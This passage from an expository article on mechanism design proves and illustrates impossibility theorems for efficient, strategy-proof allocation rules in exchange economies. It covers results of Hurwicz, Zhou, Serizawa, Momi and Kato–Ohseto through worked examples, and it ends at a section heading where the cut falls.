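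Suppose trader 1 doesn't know which of the two preferences trader 2 has, but expects trader 2 to report honestly. Under the competitive rule, trader 1 gains about 0.17 by lying if trader 2 has √(xy) and loses about 0.22 if trader 2 has 0.2x + y. Trader 1 therefore expects to gain from lying only if it thinks the first case has a probability above about 57%. Strategy-proofness doesn't depend on these probabilities, because a rule violates it if a trader would gain by lying in even one case.

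The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary that private information precludes full efficiency is therefore broader than the 1972 theorem alone supports. The Academy goes on to ask whether efficiency is possible under a less demanding equilibrium concept.

The theorem also establishes only that every rule fails in at least one case, not how often. In *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, Hurwicz and Walker (1990) showed that for continuous rules the inefficiency is not confined to isolated cases, provided that the participants cannot be separated into groups with no conflicting interests. Hammond finds that, apart from trivial cases, strategy-proof exchange is possible only in environments where small changes in a trader's characteristics do not affect the competitive price.

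## Two traders without the participation condition

The proof of Hurwicz's theorem relied on individual rationality to show that a trader could gain by lying about their preferences. Without this condition, there might therefore be a rule that is efficient and strategy-proof and still divides the goods between the two traders.

Some problems have no participation condition. For example, two heirs dividing an estate own none of it beforehand, so only the total endowment matters. A dictatorial rule, which always gives everything to the same heir, is efficient and strategy-proof. With two traders, no other rule is both, although the first theorem showing this relied on some unusual preferences.

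### The 1979 theorem

That theorem is in the paper by Dasgupta and colleagues. They consider two or more traders and fixed stocks of two or more goods. Each trader may have any strictly convex preference over its own bundles that is increasing in every good. The theorem states that every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. They present it as an improvement on Hurwicz's result, which assumed individual rationality, and on a 1976 result by Satterthwaite, which assumed a differentiable rule. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, describe it as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem extended to exchange.

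The written proof covers two traders and two goods. Suppose there is one unit of each good, both traders have the utility √(xy), and a rule gives each (0.5, 0.5). If trader 1's Cobb–Douglas weight on x changes from 0.5 to 0.8, the proof shows that trader 1's amounts of x and y must still add up to 1.

They can't add up to more than 1. If trader 1 regards the two goods as almost interchangeable and cares mainly about the total, its preferences can be chosen so that the rule must give it (0.5, 0.5) when it is honest. It would then claim a weight of 0.8 to get the larger total.

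They can't add up to less than 1 either. The same reasoning applied to trader 2 shows that if trader 1 has weight 0.5 and trader 2 has weight 0.2, trader 2's total is at most 1 and trader 1's is at least 1. The weights (0.5, 0.2) produce the same contract curve as (0.8, 0.5), and the proof shows that the rule must choose the same point on it in both cases.

The only efficient division that meets this condition gives trader 1 (2/3, 1/3) and trader 2 (1/3, 2/3), which is worth 0.47 to trader 2. But trader 2 can gain by falsely reporting a weight of 0.8 as well. The contract curve is then the diagonal again, so the rule must give each trader (0.5, 0.5) again, which is worth 0.5 to trader 2.

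The proof uses the odd preferences to compare two cases in which both traders' reports differ, which strategy-proofness alone does not cover. Dasgupta and colleagues get around this by ruling out ties. Their traders rank bundles by Cobb–Douglas utility and, among bundles with the same utility, prefer the one with more x. On a wide enough domain of such preferences, if no single trader can manipulate a rule, traders cannot manipulate it jointly either.

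These preferences are not continuous. A trader of this kind with the utility √(xy) strictly prefers (1, 0.25) to (0.25, 1), because both have utility 0.5 and the first contains more x. But adding any amount of y to the second bundle, however small, reverses the ranking.

Ju (2001), in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, points out that the 1979 conclusion depends on admitting discontinuous preferences, whereas Hurwicz's theorem applies to continuous ones. The 1979 theorem dropped the participation condition but enlarged the domain, which weakens an impossibility result. It therefore left open whether a strategy-proof, efficient and non-dictatorial rule exists for traders with continuous preferences.

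The claim about three or more traders is false. The paper does not prove it but relies on an earlier result by Maskin that was supposed to reduce it to the two-trader case. In 1981, Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein published a rule for three traders in which the third trader's report decides which of the other two gets everything. That rule is efficient and strategy-proof but has no dictator.

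Kato and Ohseto (2002), in *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies*, call the 1979 theorem an attempt to replace individual rationality with the weaker requirement that the rule not be dictatorial. "Attempt" is an accurate description of the theorem as stated, but its conclusion for two traders was correct.

### Zhou's theorem

Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that with two traders and at least two goods, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial when the domain consists of all strictly convex classical preferences. The paper appeared in a journal in 1991, and most later work cites it by that year.

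In Zhou's wording, the rule must be inversely dictatorial, meaning that one fixed trader always receives nothing. With two traders, the other must then receive everything, so the rule is also dictatorial. The distinction matters for larger groups, where Zhou conjectured that someone always receives nothing.

According to Ju, Zhou also remarks that the result extends to any larger domain of strictly increasing preferences. To see why, suppose trader 1 is the dictator whenever both traders report classical preferences. If trader 1 has some other preference, it can get everything by reporting a classical one, so the rule must also give trader 1 everything for an honest report. Trader 2 can't obtain anything with a non-classical report, because a trader 2 with classical preferences would then gain by making the same report. The two-trader part of the 1979 theorem therefore follows from Zhou's.

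The proof below uses a method that Hashimoto introduced in 2008 and Takeshi Momi simplified. It works with smooth indifference curves, whereas Zhou's proof uses preferences with kinked ones. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, adds that Zhou's proof needs traders who may want the goods in almost fixed proportions.

### Option sets

Fix trader 2's report and let trader 1 try every report in the domain. The bundles that trader 1 can obtain in this way form its option set:

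O₁(R₂) = { f₁(R₁, R₂) : R₁ in the domain }.

A rule is strategy-proof for trader 1 exactly when trader 1 always receives its favourite bundle in this option set. If the set contained a better bundle, trader 1 could get it by reporting different preferences. Momi (2017) says in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* that the option set completely describes how a trader's bundle responds to its own preferences.

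The rules from earlier sections have different option sets. Under a dictatorial rule, each trader has only one option, which is the total endowment for the dictator and nothing for the other trader. Under the rule with a fixed price of one unit of y per unit of x, suppose trader 2 reports the utility function √(xy) and so wants to swap half a unit. Trader 1's options are then the bundles on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the rule gives trader 1 the best of them.

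Under the competitive rule, the same report from trader 2 leaves (0.9, 0.5) in trader 1's option set, but if trader 1 has utility √(xy) and reports it honestly, he receives only (0.5, 0.5). The rule is not strategy-proof because it doesn't always give traders the best bundle in their option sets.

### Monotonic transformations

Suppose a trader with preference R receives the bundle z. A new preference R′ is a monotonic transformation of R at z if every other bundle that is at least as good as z under R′ is strictly better than z under R. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, describe this as bending the indifference curve upward at z.

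For example, the utility xy/(x + y) represents a monotonic transformation, at the bundle (0.5, 0.5), of the preference represented by √(xy). Both utilities give the same marginal rate of substitution there, but the indifference curve for xy/(x + y) is more sharply curved. Under √(xy), the bundle (0.9, 0.3) is better than (0.5, 0.5), with a utility of 0.52 against 0.5. Under xy/(x + y) it is worse, with 0.225 against 0.25.

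If a rule is strategy-proof, a trader who switches from R to R′ keeps the same bundle. Suppose instead that the trader receives z when reporting R and a different bundle z′ when reporting R′. A trader whose true preference is R′ must find z′ at least as good as z, or they would report R. Because R′ is a monotonic transformation of R at z, z′ is then strictly better than z under R. A trader whose true preference is R would therefore report R′, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

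Dasgupta and colleagues relied on a related property of domains, which they call richness. Suppose bundle a compares at least as well with bundle b under a second preference as under a first. A rich domain must then contain a third preference under which every bundle that was no better than a under the first preference is still no better than a, and every bundle that was no better than b under the second is still no better than b. They show that the continuous, increasing and strictly convex preferences form a rich domain, because the lower of two suitably scaled utilities gives the third preference.

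### One trader's report cannot affect the other's welfare

Suppose an efficient and strategy-proof rule gives both traders a share of the goods for some pair of reports. To keep the numbers simple, let each trader report the utility function √(xy) and receive (0.5, 0.5).

When trader 2's report is fixed, trader 1's option set can be drawn as a curve in the Edgeworth box. Trader 1 receives its favourite point on this curve, so its indifference curve touches the option set there without crossing it. Because the division is efficient, trader 1's indifference curve also touches trader 2's there. The option set therefore has the same slope as trader 2's indifference curve at that point.

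The option set runs in the direction of trader 2's indifference curve at every point, since each point is the choice of some possible trader 1. A path that always follows the direction of trader 2's indifference curves stays on one of them, so trader 1's option set must lie on a single indifference curve of trader 2. The curve appears turned over in the box because trader 2's bundle is measured from the opposite corner.

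The algebra is short if everything is differentiable. Let trader 1's preference vary smoothly with a number s, and let (x(s), y(s)) be the bundle it receives. An honest trader must not gain from a slightly different report, so

(∂u₁/∂x) · x′(s) + (∂u₁/∂y) · y′(s) = 0.

By efficiency, trader 2's marginal utilities are k times trader 1's for some positive number k. Trader 2 loses whatever goods trader 1 gains, so trader 2's utility changes at the rate −k times the left side of this equation, which is zero.

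Momi (2011), in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with Cobb-Douglas preferences*, also covers rules that aren't differentiable. His proof has two stages, and the first shows that a trader's bundle can't jump when its own preference changes slightly. If it did, the bundles before and after the jump would both have to be efficient. They would also have to be equally good for the trader, because otherwise it could gain by reporting a preference very close to its true one. But the contract curve crosses each indifference curve only once, so the two bundles must be the same.

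Suppose trader 2's utility fell as trader 1's report moved from one preference to another. At some point along the way, a small further change in the report would reduce trader 2's utility at a nonzero rate. Because the division is efficient, a small change that hurts trader 2 at a nonzero rate helps trader 1, so trader 1 would exaggerate in that direction. If trader 2's utility rose instead, trader 1 would exaggerate in the opposite direction.

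Trader 2's utility therefore depends only on its own preference, and the same is true of trader 1, by the same argument with the traders swapped. In the example, a trader 2 with utility function √(xy) must always get a utility of 0.5, whatever trader 1 reports.

### Bending a curve produces a contradiction

The utility of 0.5 determines what trader 1 can obtain when trader 2 reports √(xy). Its options lie on the curve

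(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1/4.

If trader 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on x, its favorite bundle is (0.64, 0.31), which has a utility of about 0.552. In the 1979 argument, the same trader gets (2/3, 1/3). Both bundles are derived by assuming a rule that can't exist, so neither is a real outcome.

Now go back to the trader 1 with √(xy) and let trader 2 report xy/(x + y). This is a monotonic transformation at (0.5, 0.5), so trader 2 keeps that bundle, and trader 1 keeps the rest. Trader 1's options now lie on the new indifference curve of trader 2 through this point:

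1/(1 − x) + 1/(1 − y) = 4.

Because the new curve is bent around trader 2's bundle, it demands more for trader 2 everywhere else. Trader 1's options have shrunk towards its own corner of the box, except at (0.5, 0.5). A trader 1 with √(xy) doesn't notice, because (0.5, 0.5) was its choice already. One with a weight of 0.8 does notice. The table gives the bundle that trader 1 receives in each case:

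| | Trader 2 reports √(xy) | Trader 2 reports xy/(x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 has weight 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Trader 1 has weight 0.8 | (0.64, 0.31) | (0.59, 0.36) |

The new bundle in the bottom row gives trader 1 a utility of about 0.534 instead of 0.552. But trader 1's welfare was not supposed to depend on trader 2's report, so the rule can't exist.

The contradiction corresponds to a lie that benefits trader 2. Suppose trader 2's true utility is √(xy) and trader 1 has weight 0.8. If trader 2 reports honestly, it gets (0.36, 0.69), which gives it utility 0.5. If it reports xy/(x + y) instead, it gets (0.41, 0.64), which raises its true utility to about 0.512. The lie makes the goods seem harder for trader 2 to substitute, so it appears to need more of one good to make up for having less of the other.

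The argument can start from any division in which both traders hold some of each good. Let trader 2 have a second preference whose indifference curve bends more sharply around its bundle, and let trader 1 have a different marginal rate of substitution at that point. The rule must then choose another point on trader 2's new curve. Under its original preference, trader 2 strictly prefers every other point on that curve to its starting bundle, so it gains by reporting the second preference.

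### From all or nothing to a dictator

With preferences like √(xy), a bundle that lacks one of the goods is worth nothing to its owner, so efficiency requires that the other trader get whatever is in it. Once the proof excludes divisions in which both traders hold some of each good, the only efficient divisions left give everything to one trader.

It remains to show that the same trader receives everything for every pair of reports. Suppose trader 1 receives everything for one pair. If trader 1's preference changes, trader 1 can still get everything by repeating its old report, so the rule must still give it everything. If trader 2's preference changes, trader 2 must still receive nothing, because otherwise it would have gained by reporting the new preference while it held the old one. Any pair of reports can be reached from any other by changing one report at a time, so trader 1 receives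 everything for every pair.

The same steps work with smooth preferences that are increasing even at the edges of the box, such as those represented by √x + √y and more sharply curved versions of it. The earlier argument about larger domains then extends the result to all classical preferences, which gives Zhou's theorem.

The theorem implies that any strategy-proof and efficient rule for dividing the estate between the two heirs always gives everything to the same heir. Splitting the estate equally is strategy-proof but can leave gains from trade unrealized. Letting the heirs trade from equal shares at market-clearing prices is efficient, but an heir can sometimes gain by misreporting preferences.

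### Why the argument needs two traders

With two traders, trader 2 gets whatever trader 1 does not take, so a curve of options for trader 1 is also a curve of outcomes for trader 2. If there are three traders, the rule can split the remainder between the other two in many ways, and trader 1's option set need not follow anyone's indifference curve.

An exception is the case in which all the other traders have the same preference. Momi (2011), in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*, shows that if this preference is smooth and its indifference curves are scaled copies of one another, the others can be treated as a single trader who holds the sum of their bundles. Trader 1's report can't change how good that sum is, but it may change how the others divide it.

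Monotonic transformations are also less useful with three or more traders. A trader who reports one still gets the same bundle, but the new report may redistribute goods among the others. Economists call a rule that allows this bossy. Kato and Ohseto note that no rule for two traders is bossy, since a trader who keeps the same bundle leaves the same goods for the other.

The last step of the proof fails with three traders for the same reason. With two traders, a trader who receives nothing whatever they report can't affect the outcome. In Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's rule for three, the trader who never receives anything determines which of the other two receives everything, and has no reason to lie.

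## Participation, equal treatment and a guaranteed minimum with any number of traders

In 2002, thirty years after Hurwicz's theorem, Serizawa became the first to extend it from two traders to any number, with any number of goods. He also proved a second theorem that replaces the participation condition with equal treatment. Later results weakened the extra condition until it required only that every trader receive something.

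### What a third trader changes

Suppose three traders share 3 units of each of two goods, and all of them have the utility √(xy). If trader 1 gets (1, 1), the others have (2, 2) left to share. The rule can give them (1, 1) each, or (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), or give everything left to one of them. All of these divisions are efficient, so trader 1's bundle doesn't determine what each of the others gets, as it would if there were only one other trader.

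A change in trader 1's report may also leave trader 1 with (1, 1) but move goods from trader 2 to trader 3. Strategy-proofness for trader 1 does not restrict this. Momi mentions a common belief that this possibility, called bossiness, makes economies with many traders difficult.

### Serizawa's two theorems

Serizawa's domain consists of classical preferences that are also smooth (without kinks) and homothetic. A preference is homothetic if multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes how the trader ranks them, so every indifference curve is a scaled copy of every other. The utilities √(xy) and xy/(x + y) both represent such preferences.

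On this domain, for any finite number of traders and goods (at least two of each), Serizawa proved that

- no efficient and strategy-proof rule is individually rational, and
- no efficient and strategy-proof rule is symmetric.

A rule is symmetric, or satisfies equal treatment, if it gives traders who report the same preference bundles that they find equally good. Both results, like Hurwicz's theorem, carry over to any larger domain, including the domain of all classical preferences.

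In Momi's domain, a bundle that lacks one of the goods is no better for its owner than having nothing, as with Cobb–Douglas preferences. Individual rationality would therefore not constrain what a trader with such an endowment receives, so the comparisons below assume that every trader owns some of every good.

Equal treatment seems a mild requirement, since it applies only to traders with identical preferences. Several stronger fairness conditions imply either it or individual rationality. Ju (2003) defines two of them in *Continuous selections from the Pareto correspondence and non-manipulability in exchange economies*. Under "no-envy", nobody prefers another trader's bundle to their own. Two traders with the same preference must then find their bundles equally good, so no-envy implies equal treatment. The "equal division lower bound" requires each trader to find their bundle at least as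 good as an equal share of the total endowment. This is individual rationality for traders who each start with an equal share. Serizawa's theorems therefore imply that no efficient and strategy-proof rule satisfies either condition.

Some problems of fair division avoid this conflict. Suppose three people must divide 6 litres of wine, and their favourite amounts are 1, 3 and 4 litres. Each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. The uniform rule sets a common cap, here 2.5 litres, and gives them 1, 2.5 and 2.5 litres. The person who wants 3 litres gains nothing by asking for more, because the cap stays the same, and gets less by asking for less than 2.5. Bonifacio (2025), in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*, notes that for one good and preferences like these, the uniform rule is the only efficient and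 strategy-proof rule that satisfies equal treatment. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) reports that other efficient and strategy-proof rules for this problem guarantee each person a level of welfare based on their endowment.

The impossibility holds again when there are several goods. Bonifacio considers people who may have a favourite amount of each good. This includes people who always want more of everything, since their favourite amount is all there is. Bonifacio's domain therefore contains Serizawa's, and the theorem on equal treatment applies to it.

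### Making the other traders alike

According to Goswami and colleagues, Serizawa's proof and its successors all give every trader but one the same preference, which reduces the problem to one with two traders. This is the exception mentioned earlier, in which the others count as a single trader and trader 1's report cannot change how good the others' combined bundle is. The reduction works because efficiency requires traders with the same smooth, homothetic preference to hold the goods in the same proportions, if they receive anything.

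The example below follows Momi's version of the proof, but assumes equal treatment to keep the numbers simple. Three traders again share 3 units of each good. If all three report √(xy), or all three report xy/(x + y), each must get (1, 1).

Now hold the reports of traders 2 and 3 fixed and vary trader 1's. If the other two report √(xy), what trader 1 leaves for them must stay as good as (2, 2), so trader 1's bundle lies on the curve

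(3 − x)(3 − y) = 4.

If they report xy/(x + y), it lies on

1/(3 − x) + 1/(3 − y) = 1.

Both curves pass through (1, 1), but everywhere else the second gives trader 1 less. Suppose that trader 1 has a Cobb–Douglas preference with a weight of 0.8 on x when facing the first pair of reports, and 0.9 when facing the second. Choosing the best point on each curve gives these divisions:

| Trader 1's weight | Traders 2 and 3 report | Trader 1 gets | Traders 2 and 3 each get |
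|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | √(xy) | (1.382, 0.528) | (0.809, 1.236) |
| 0.9 | xy/(x + y) | (1.377, 0.394) | (0.811, 1.303) |

Trader 1 gets more of both goods in the first row than in the second. This does not yet violate strategy-proofness, because the other traders' reports also differ between the rows, and trader 1 cannot change those.

The next step in the proof is therefore to find a third preference that traders 2 and 3 could report in both rows without changing what trader 1 gets. It must be a monotonic transformation of √(xy) at the bundle (0.809, 1.236) and of xy/(x + y) at (0.811, 1.303), which means its indifference curves must bend more sharply than the original ones around each of those bundles. Momi gives a condition under which a single preference can meet both requirements, and these numbers satisfy it.

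If trader 2 switches from its preference in the first row to the third preference, strategy-proofness implies that it keeps (0.809, 1.236) and that its marginal rate of substitution stays the same. Efficiency requires the other two traders to have that rate as well. With homothetic preferences, the rate fixes the ratio of goods in each of their bundles, so each bundle can only scale up or down. The two bundles must add up to what trader 2 leaves, (2.191, 1.764). Because trader 1 holds mostly x and trader 3 mostly y, growing one bundle and shrinking the other would change the total, so both traders keep exactly what they had.

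Trader 3 can then switch in the same way, and trader 1 still has (1.382, 0.528). By the same argument, trader 1 still has (1.377, 0.394) in the second row after both other traders switch. The two rows now differ only in trader 1's report. If trader 1's true weight is 0.9, they can report 0.8 and get more of both goods, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

This argument works for any number of traders. The others switch one at a time, and because they all hold the goods in the same proportions, trader 1's bundle is determined at every step. With four or more traders, the proportions alone do not determine how the others divide the rest, but the proof does not depend on that division.

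The argument requires each trader who switches to hold something. A trader with nothing still has nothing after switching, but the others' marginal rates of substitution then don't have to match that trader's, and the rule can choose an entirely different division. Equal treatment prevents this in the example because traders 2 and 3 start with equal bundles. Individual rationality also prevents it when everyone owns some of every good.

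### However small the guarantee

Serizawa and Weymark (2002), in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees*, showed that even without either of Serizawa's conditions, an efficient and strategy-proof rule cannot guarantee everyone a modest amount. The article appeared in a journal in 2003.

A rule has a minimum consumption guarantee if there is some positive number ε such that every trader's bundle has size at least ε, whatever the reports. The size of a bundle is its distance from zero, which is √(x² + y²) for amounts x and y of two goods. The number ε can be as small as the designer likes, but it must be the same for all reports. For any rule the theorem covers and any such ε, some trader gets a bundle smaller than ε for some list of reports.

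Goswami and colleagues found an easier proof on a different domain and also identified some of the reports for which the guarantee fails. There is one unit of each good, and trader i has utility θᵢ√x + y, with θᵢ > 0. An extra unit of y is always worth the same to a trader, so y works like money. These preferences are not homothetic.

If every trader holds some y, efficiency determines how they share x: trader i gets a fraction θᵢ²/(θ₁² + … + θₙ²). Only the division of y can then make honesty worthwhile, much as payments do in an auction. With two traders, the total value they get from x is √(θ₁² + θ₂²). For a division of y to make honesty best and use exactly the one unit available, this total would have to be the sum of a term that depends only on θ₁ and one that depends only on θ₂. The totals for (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4) would then have the same sum as those for (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3).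 But the first sum is about 0.99 and the second is 1, so no such division exists. Goswami and colleagues show that none exists for larger groups either.

So in any range of values, however narrow, some reports leave a trader with less than the usual fraction of x. By efficiency, this trader then gets no y. Take such a case in which every θ is below 0.01, and let this trader report a value much closer to zero.

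With the new report, the trader must get less than θ units of y, where θ is its original value. Otherwise a trader with that value would gain by making the new report falsely, since its honest bundle contains less than one unit of x and is worth less than θ. So the trader gets less than 0.01 units of y. It also gets very little x, because an efficient rule gives hardly any x to someone who hardly values it, unless that person already has all the y. If the numbers are small enough, the bundle falls below any given minimum. The trader ends up with almost nothing, even though it cares almost exclusively about y and there is a whole unit of y to share.

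### Not even a positive amount

Serizawa and Weymark's theorem leaves open whether a rule could always give everyone something without guaranteeing a minimum amount. For example, suppose a rule gave trader 1 a fraction 1 − b of both goods, where b is trader 2's reported weight on x and can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Trader 1 would always receive something, but its bundle could be arbitrarily small.

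Following the shrinking bundles to their limit is not enough to settle the question. In the last proof, the trader's bundle approaches zero as its θ approaches zero. But a trader with θ equal to zero would have no use for x, and the domain excludes such preferences. Goswami and colleagues add that the other traders' bundles are unknown along the way, and that even which trader is losing out may change.

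Momi answered the question in 2013 by proving that, on Serizawa's domain, no efficient and strategy-proof rule gives every trader a nonzero bundle for every list of reports. The proof is the one above, with a positivity condition in place of equal treatment. When all the traders report the same preference, they may now get shares of different sizes, and trader 1's share may depend on which preference it is. Trader 1's two curves therefore need not meet at (1, 1). Momi picks one bundle on each curve, close to the diagonal, so that one bundle has more of both goods than the other. The rest of the argument is the same.

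### How the conditions compare

If a trader owns (0.5, 0.3), individual rationality prevents the rule from giving it less of both goods, so it must get at least 0.5 of x or at least 0.3 of y. Its bundle therefore has a size of at least 0.3. When everyone owns some of every good, individual rationality implies a minimum guarantee, which Ju calls a much weaker condition. A minimum guarantee also implies positive consumption.

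| Condition | What each trader is promised | Implied by | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | A bundle at least as good as its endowment | none of the others | Serizawa |
| Minimum guarantee | A bundle of at least some fixed size | individual rationality | Serizawa and Weymark |
| Positive consumption | Some amount of at least one good | a minimum guarantee | Momi |
| Equal treatment | A bundle as good as that of anyone with the same preference | none of the others | Serizawa |

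Momi's theorem assumes less than the two above it in the table, so it implies both. Equal treatment neither implies nor follows from the condition that everyone always gets something. A rule that satisfies equal treatment can leave a trader with nothing if nobody else has the same preference, and a rule that always gives everyone something can still favour one of two identical traders.

Serizawa and Weymark describe their result as a "fundamental conflict between efficiency and distributional goals" when the rule must be strategy-proof. For example, an agency that distributes food and fuel among households may want each of them to receive at least a small ration. If its rule is efficient and strategy-proof, then for some combination of preferences a household gets nothing, even though there is enough for everyone. This problem arises even though the ration is defined in goods and doesn't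 require the agency to compare the welfare of different households.

The agency can guarantee its minimum if it drops either efficiency or strategy-proofness. As with the two heirs, it can divide the goods equally, which is not efficient, or have the households trade competitively from equal shares, which is not strategy-proof. If the equal shares count as the households' endowments, both methods satisfy every condition in the table.

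### What the conditions leave undescribed

These theorems exclude efficient and strategy-proof rules that have an added property, but they provide little information about the rules that remain. Goswami and colleagues call the minimum-consumption theorem illuminating but "far from being a characterization", because it does not show what a rule does for an arbitrary list of reports. Momi's positivity theorem has the same limitation, since it establishes only that someone gets nothing in at least one case, which might be very unusual.

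With three traders, for example, the theorems in the table allow a rule that leaves trader 3 with nothing for some reports and trader 1 with nothing for others, while the remaining two share the goods. They also allow a rule that gives all three a share in most cases. Excluding these possibilities required a full description of the efficient and strategy-proof rules, which Momi gave for three traders in 2013 and for any number in 2020.

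## Three or more traders: every efficient strategy-proof rule gives all to one person

With two traders, every efficient and strategy-proof rule always gives the total endowment to the same trader. With three or more, such a rule still gives everything to one trader, but which trader gets it can depend on the preferences the traders report. Economists have known about rules of this kind since 1981, and in 2020 Momi proved that no other rules are both efficient and strategy-proof.

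### A trader who picks the winner but never wins

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981), in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*, constructed the first of these rules, for three traders. It divides all possible preferences into two classes, and they can be divided in any way. For example, the first class could contain every preference that ranks the bundle (2, 1) at least as high as (1, 2), and the second class all the others. Trader 3 never receives anything. Trader 1 receives the total endowment if trader 3's report is in the first class, and trader 2 receives it if the report is in the second.

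The rule is efficient because one trader always receives everything. It is also strategy-proof, because it ignores what traders 1 and 2 report, and trader 3 gets nothing regardless of its own report. The rule is not dictatorial, because the trader who receives everything is not always the same one.

Kato and Ohseto describe a version for any larger number of traders. It divides the last trader's possible preferences into as many classes as there are other traders, and a different one of those traders gets everything in each class.

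These rules use the last trader's tastes only to choose who gets everything, not to find gains from trade, and a coin toss could make that choice equally well. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, finds the rules unappealing because one trader always takes everything and because a tiny change in a report can move the entire endowment. For instance, if trader 3 has Cobb–Douglas preferences, lowering its weight on x from 0.50 to 0.49 moves its report from the first class to the second, and the entire endowment goes to trader 2 instead of trader 1.

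Trader 3 has no reason to prefer telling the truth to lying. Suppose its true preference would make trader 2 the winner. Trader 1 could offer trader 3 a tenth of all the goods in exchange for a report in the first class, and both would gain. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this deal, because it rules out only gains that a trader can make alone. Thomson points out that someone who would benefit from another trader's false report has an incentive to suggest it, and may need to give that trader something afterwards to make sure they follow through.

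### Bossiness and Zhou's conjecture

The rule is bossy, because trader 3 can change what the others get without changing its own bundle. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced the opposite property in the same article. A rule f is non-bossy if, for every trader i and all reports,

fᵢ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) = fᵢ(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) implies f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) = f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

In words, if a new report leaves trader i's own bundle unchanged, it must leave everyone else's bundle unchanged too.

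According to Thomson, they defended non-bossiness by arguing that it keeps rules informationally simple. Thomson is not convinced, because some bossy rules are simple in this sense and some non-bossy rules are not. Dictatorial rules are also non-bossy, although the name suggests a more even spread of influence. The word doesn't have its everyday meaning either, since traders who care only about their own bundles get no satisfaction from ordering others about. Thomson concludes that the condition is useful mainly as a technical aid in proving theorems.

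When Zhou proved the two-trader theorem, the only known efficient and strategy-proof rules were dictatorial rules and those of Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's type. All of them are inversely dictatorial, and Zhou conjectured that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for three or more traders is too.

### Four traders and a counterexample

Kato and Ohseto showed in 2002 that the conjecture is false for four or more traders. Their rule again splits all preferences into two classes, A and B. Traders 1, 2 and 3 form a ring in that order, with trader 1 following trader 3. A trader in the ring receives everything if the previous trader reports a preference in class B and the next trader reports one in class A. If nobody in the ring qualifies, trader 4 receives everything.

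In the table below, BAB means that traders 1 and 3 report preferences in class B and trader 2 reports one in class A.

| Reports of traders 1, 2 and 3 | Who receives everything | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AAB, BAB | Trader 1 | Trader 2 reports A and trader 3 reports B |
| BAA, BBA | Trader 2 | Trader 3 reports A and trader 1 reports B |
| ABA, ABB | Trader 3 | Trader 1 reports A and trader 2 reports B |
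| AAA, BBB | Trader 4 | Traders 1, 2 and 3 all report the same class |

Each of the eight combinations appears exactly once, so there is always exactly one winner and the rule is efficient. It is strategy-proof because whether a trader wins depends only on the other traders' reports. Trader 1, for example, wins with AAB and still wins after switching to BAB. If all three traders in the ring report A, trader 1 can switch to B, but then trader 2 wins. Trader 4's report has no effect.

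No trader always receives nothing, because each gets the whole endowment in some cases. But the rule is bossy. If the reports are AAB and trader 2 switches from A to B, the whole endowment moves from trader 1 to trader 3, while trader 2 gets nothing either way.

A cube helps show why the rule needs a fourth trader. Its corners are the eight combinations, and each edge joins two that differ in only one trader's report. If trader 1 wins at one corner, trader 1 must also win at the corner reached by changing only trader 1's report. The same applies to traders 2 and 3. Each of the three wins along one edge, which accounts for six corners and leaves the opposite corners AAA and BBB. Trader 1 cannot win at AAA, because trader 1 would then also have to win at BAA, where trader 2 already wins. Traders 2 and 3 are ruled out for the same reason. Trader 4 can win at both corners because the cube does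 not include trader 4's report.

If each trader in the ring independently reports A or B with equal probability, each of the four traders has a one in four chance of winning. The rule then works like a fair lottery, but one trader still gets everything.

The same construction works for more traders, with all but the last in the ring. With five traders, the four in the ring have sixteen possible combinations of reports. Each of the four wins in two of them, and the fifth trader wins in the other eight. Kato and Ohseto developed these rules from an example in Ohseto's earlier work on allocating an indivisible good. The two problems are related because a rule that never divides the endowment treats it as a single object.

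### Why three traders are not enough

Kato and Ohseto also proved that no rule like this exists for three traders. Suppose a strategy-proof rule always gives everything to one of three traders, and each trader wins for some list of reports. Let trader 1 win when the reports are (a₁, a₂, a₃), trader 2 when they are (b₁, b₂, b₃), and trader 3 when they are (c₁, c₂, c₃).

As in the two-trader proof, a winner who changes only its own report still wins, and a trader with nothing who changes only its own report still gets nothing. Now consider the mixed list (c₁, a₂, b₃):

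- Trader 1 wins at (a₁, a₂, a₃), so it also wins at (c₁, a₂, a₃). Trader 3 gets nothing there, and still gets nothing when it changes its report to b₃.
- Trader 2 wins at (b₁, b₂, b₃), so it also wins at (b₁, a₂, b₃). Trader 1 gets nothing there, and still gets nothing when it changes its report to c₁.
- Trader 3 wins at (c₁, c₂, c₃), so it also wins at (c₁, c₂, b₃). Trader 2 gets nothing there, and still gets nothing when it changes its report to a₂.

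All three changes lead to the mixed list, so nobody receives anything there, which contradicts the assumption that someone always wins. Therefore, if a strategy-proof rule for three traders always has a single winner, at least one of the traders never receives anything.

This did not settle Zhou's conjecture for three traders, because the proof assumes that the rule never divides the goods. Kato and Ohseto called a rule alternately dictatorial if it always gives the total endowment to one trader, though which trader may depend on the reports. Every efficient and strategy-proof rule known at the time was of this kind, and they asked whether any other exists.

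A positive answer would have meant that an efficient, strategy-proof rule can sometimes let people share the goods.

### Three traders, and rules that are not bossy

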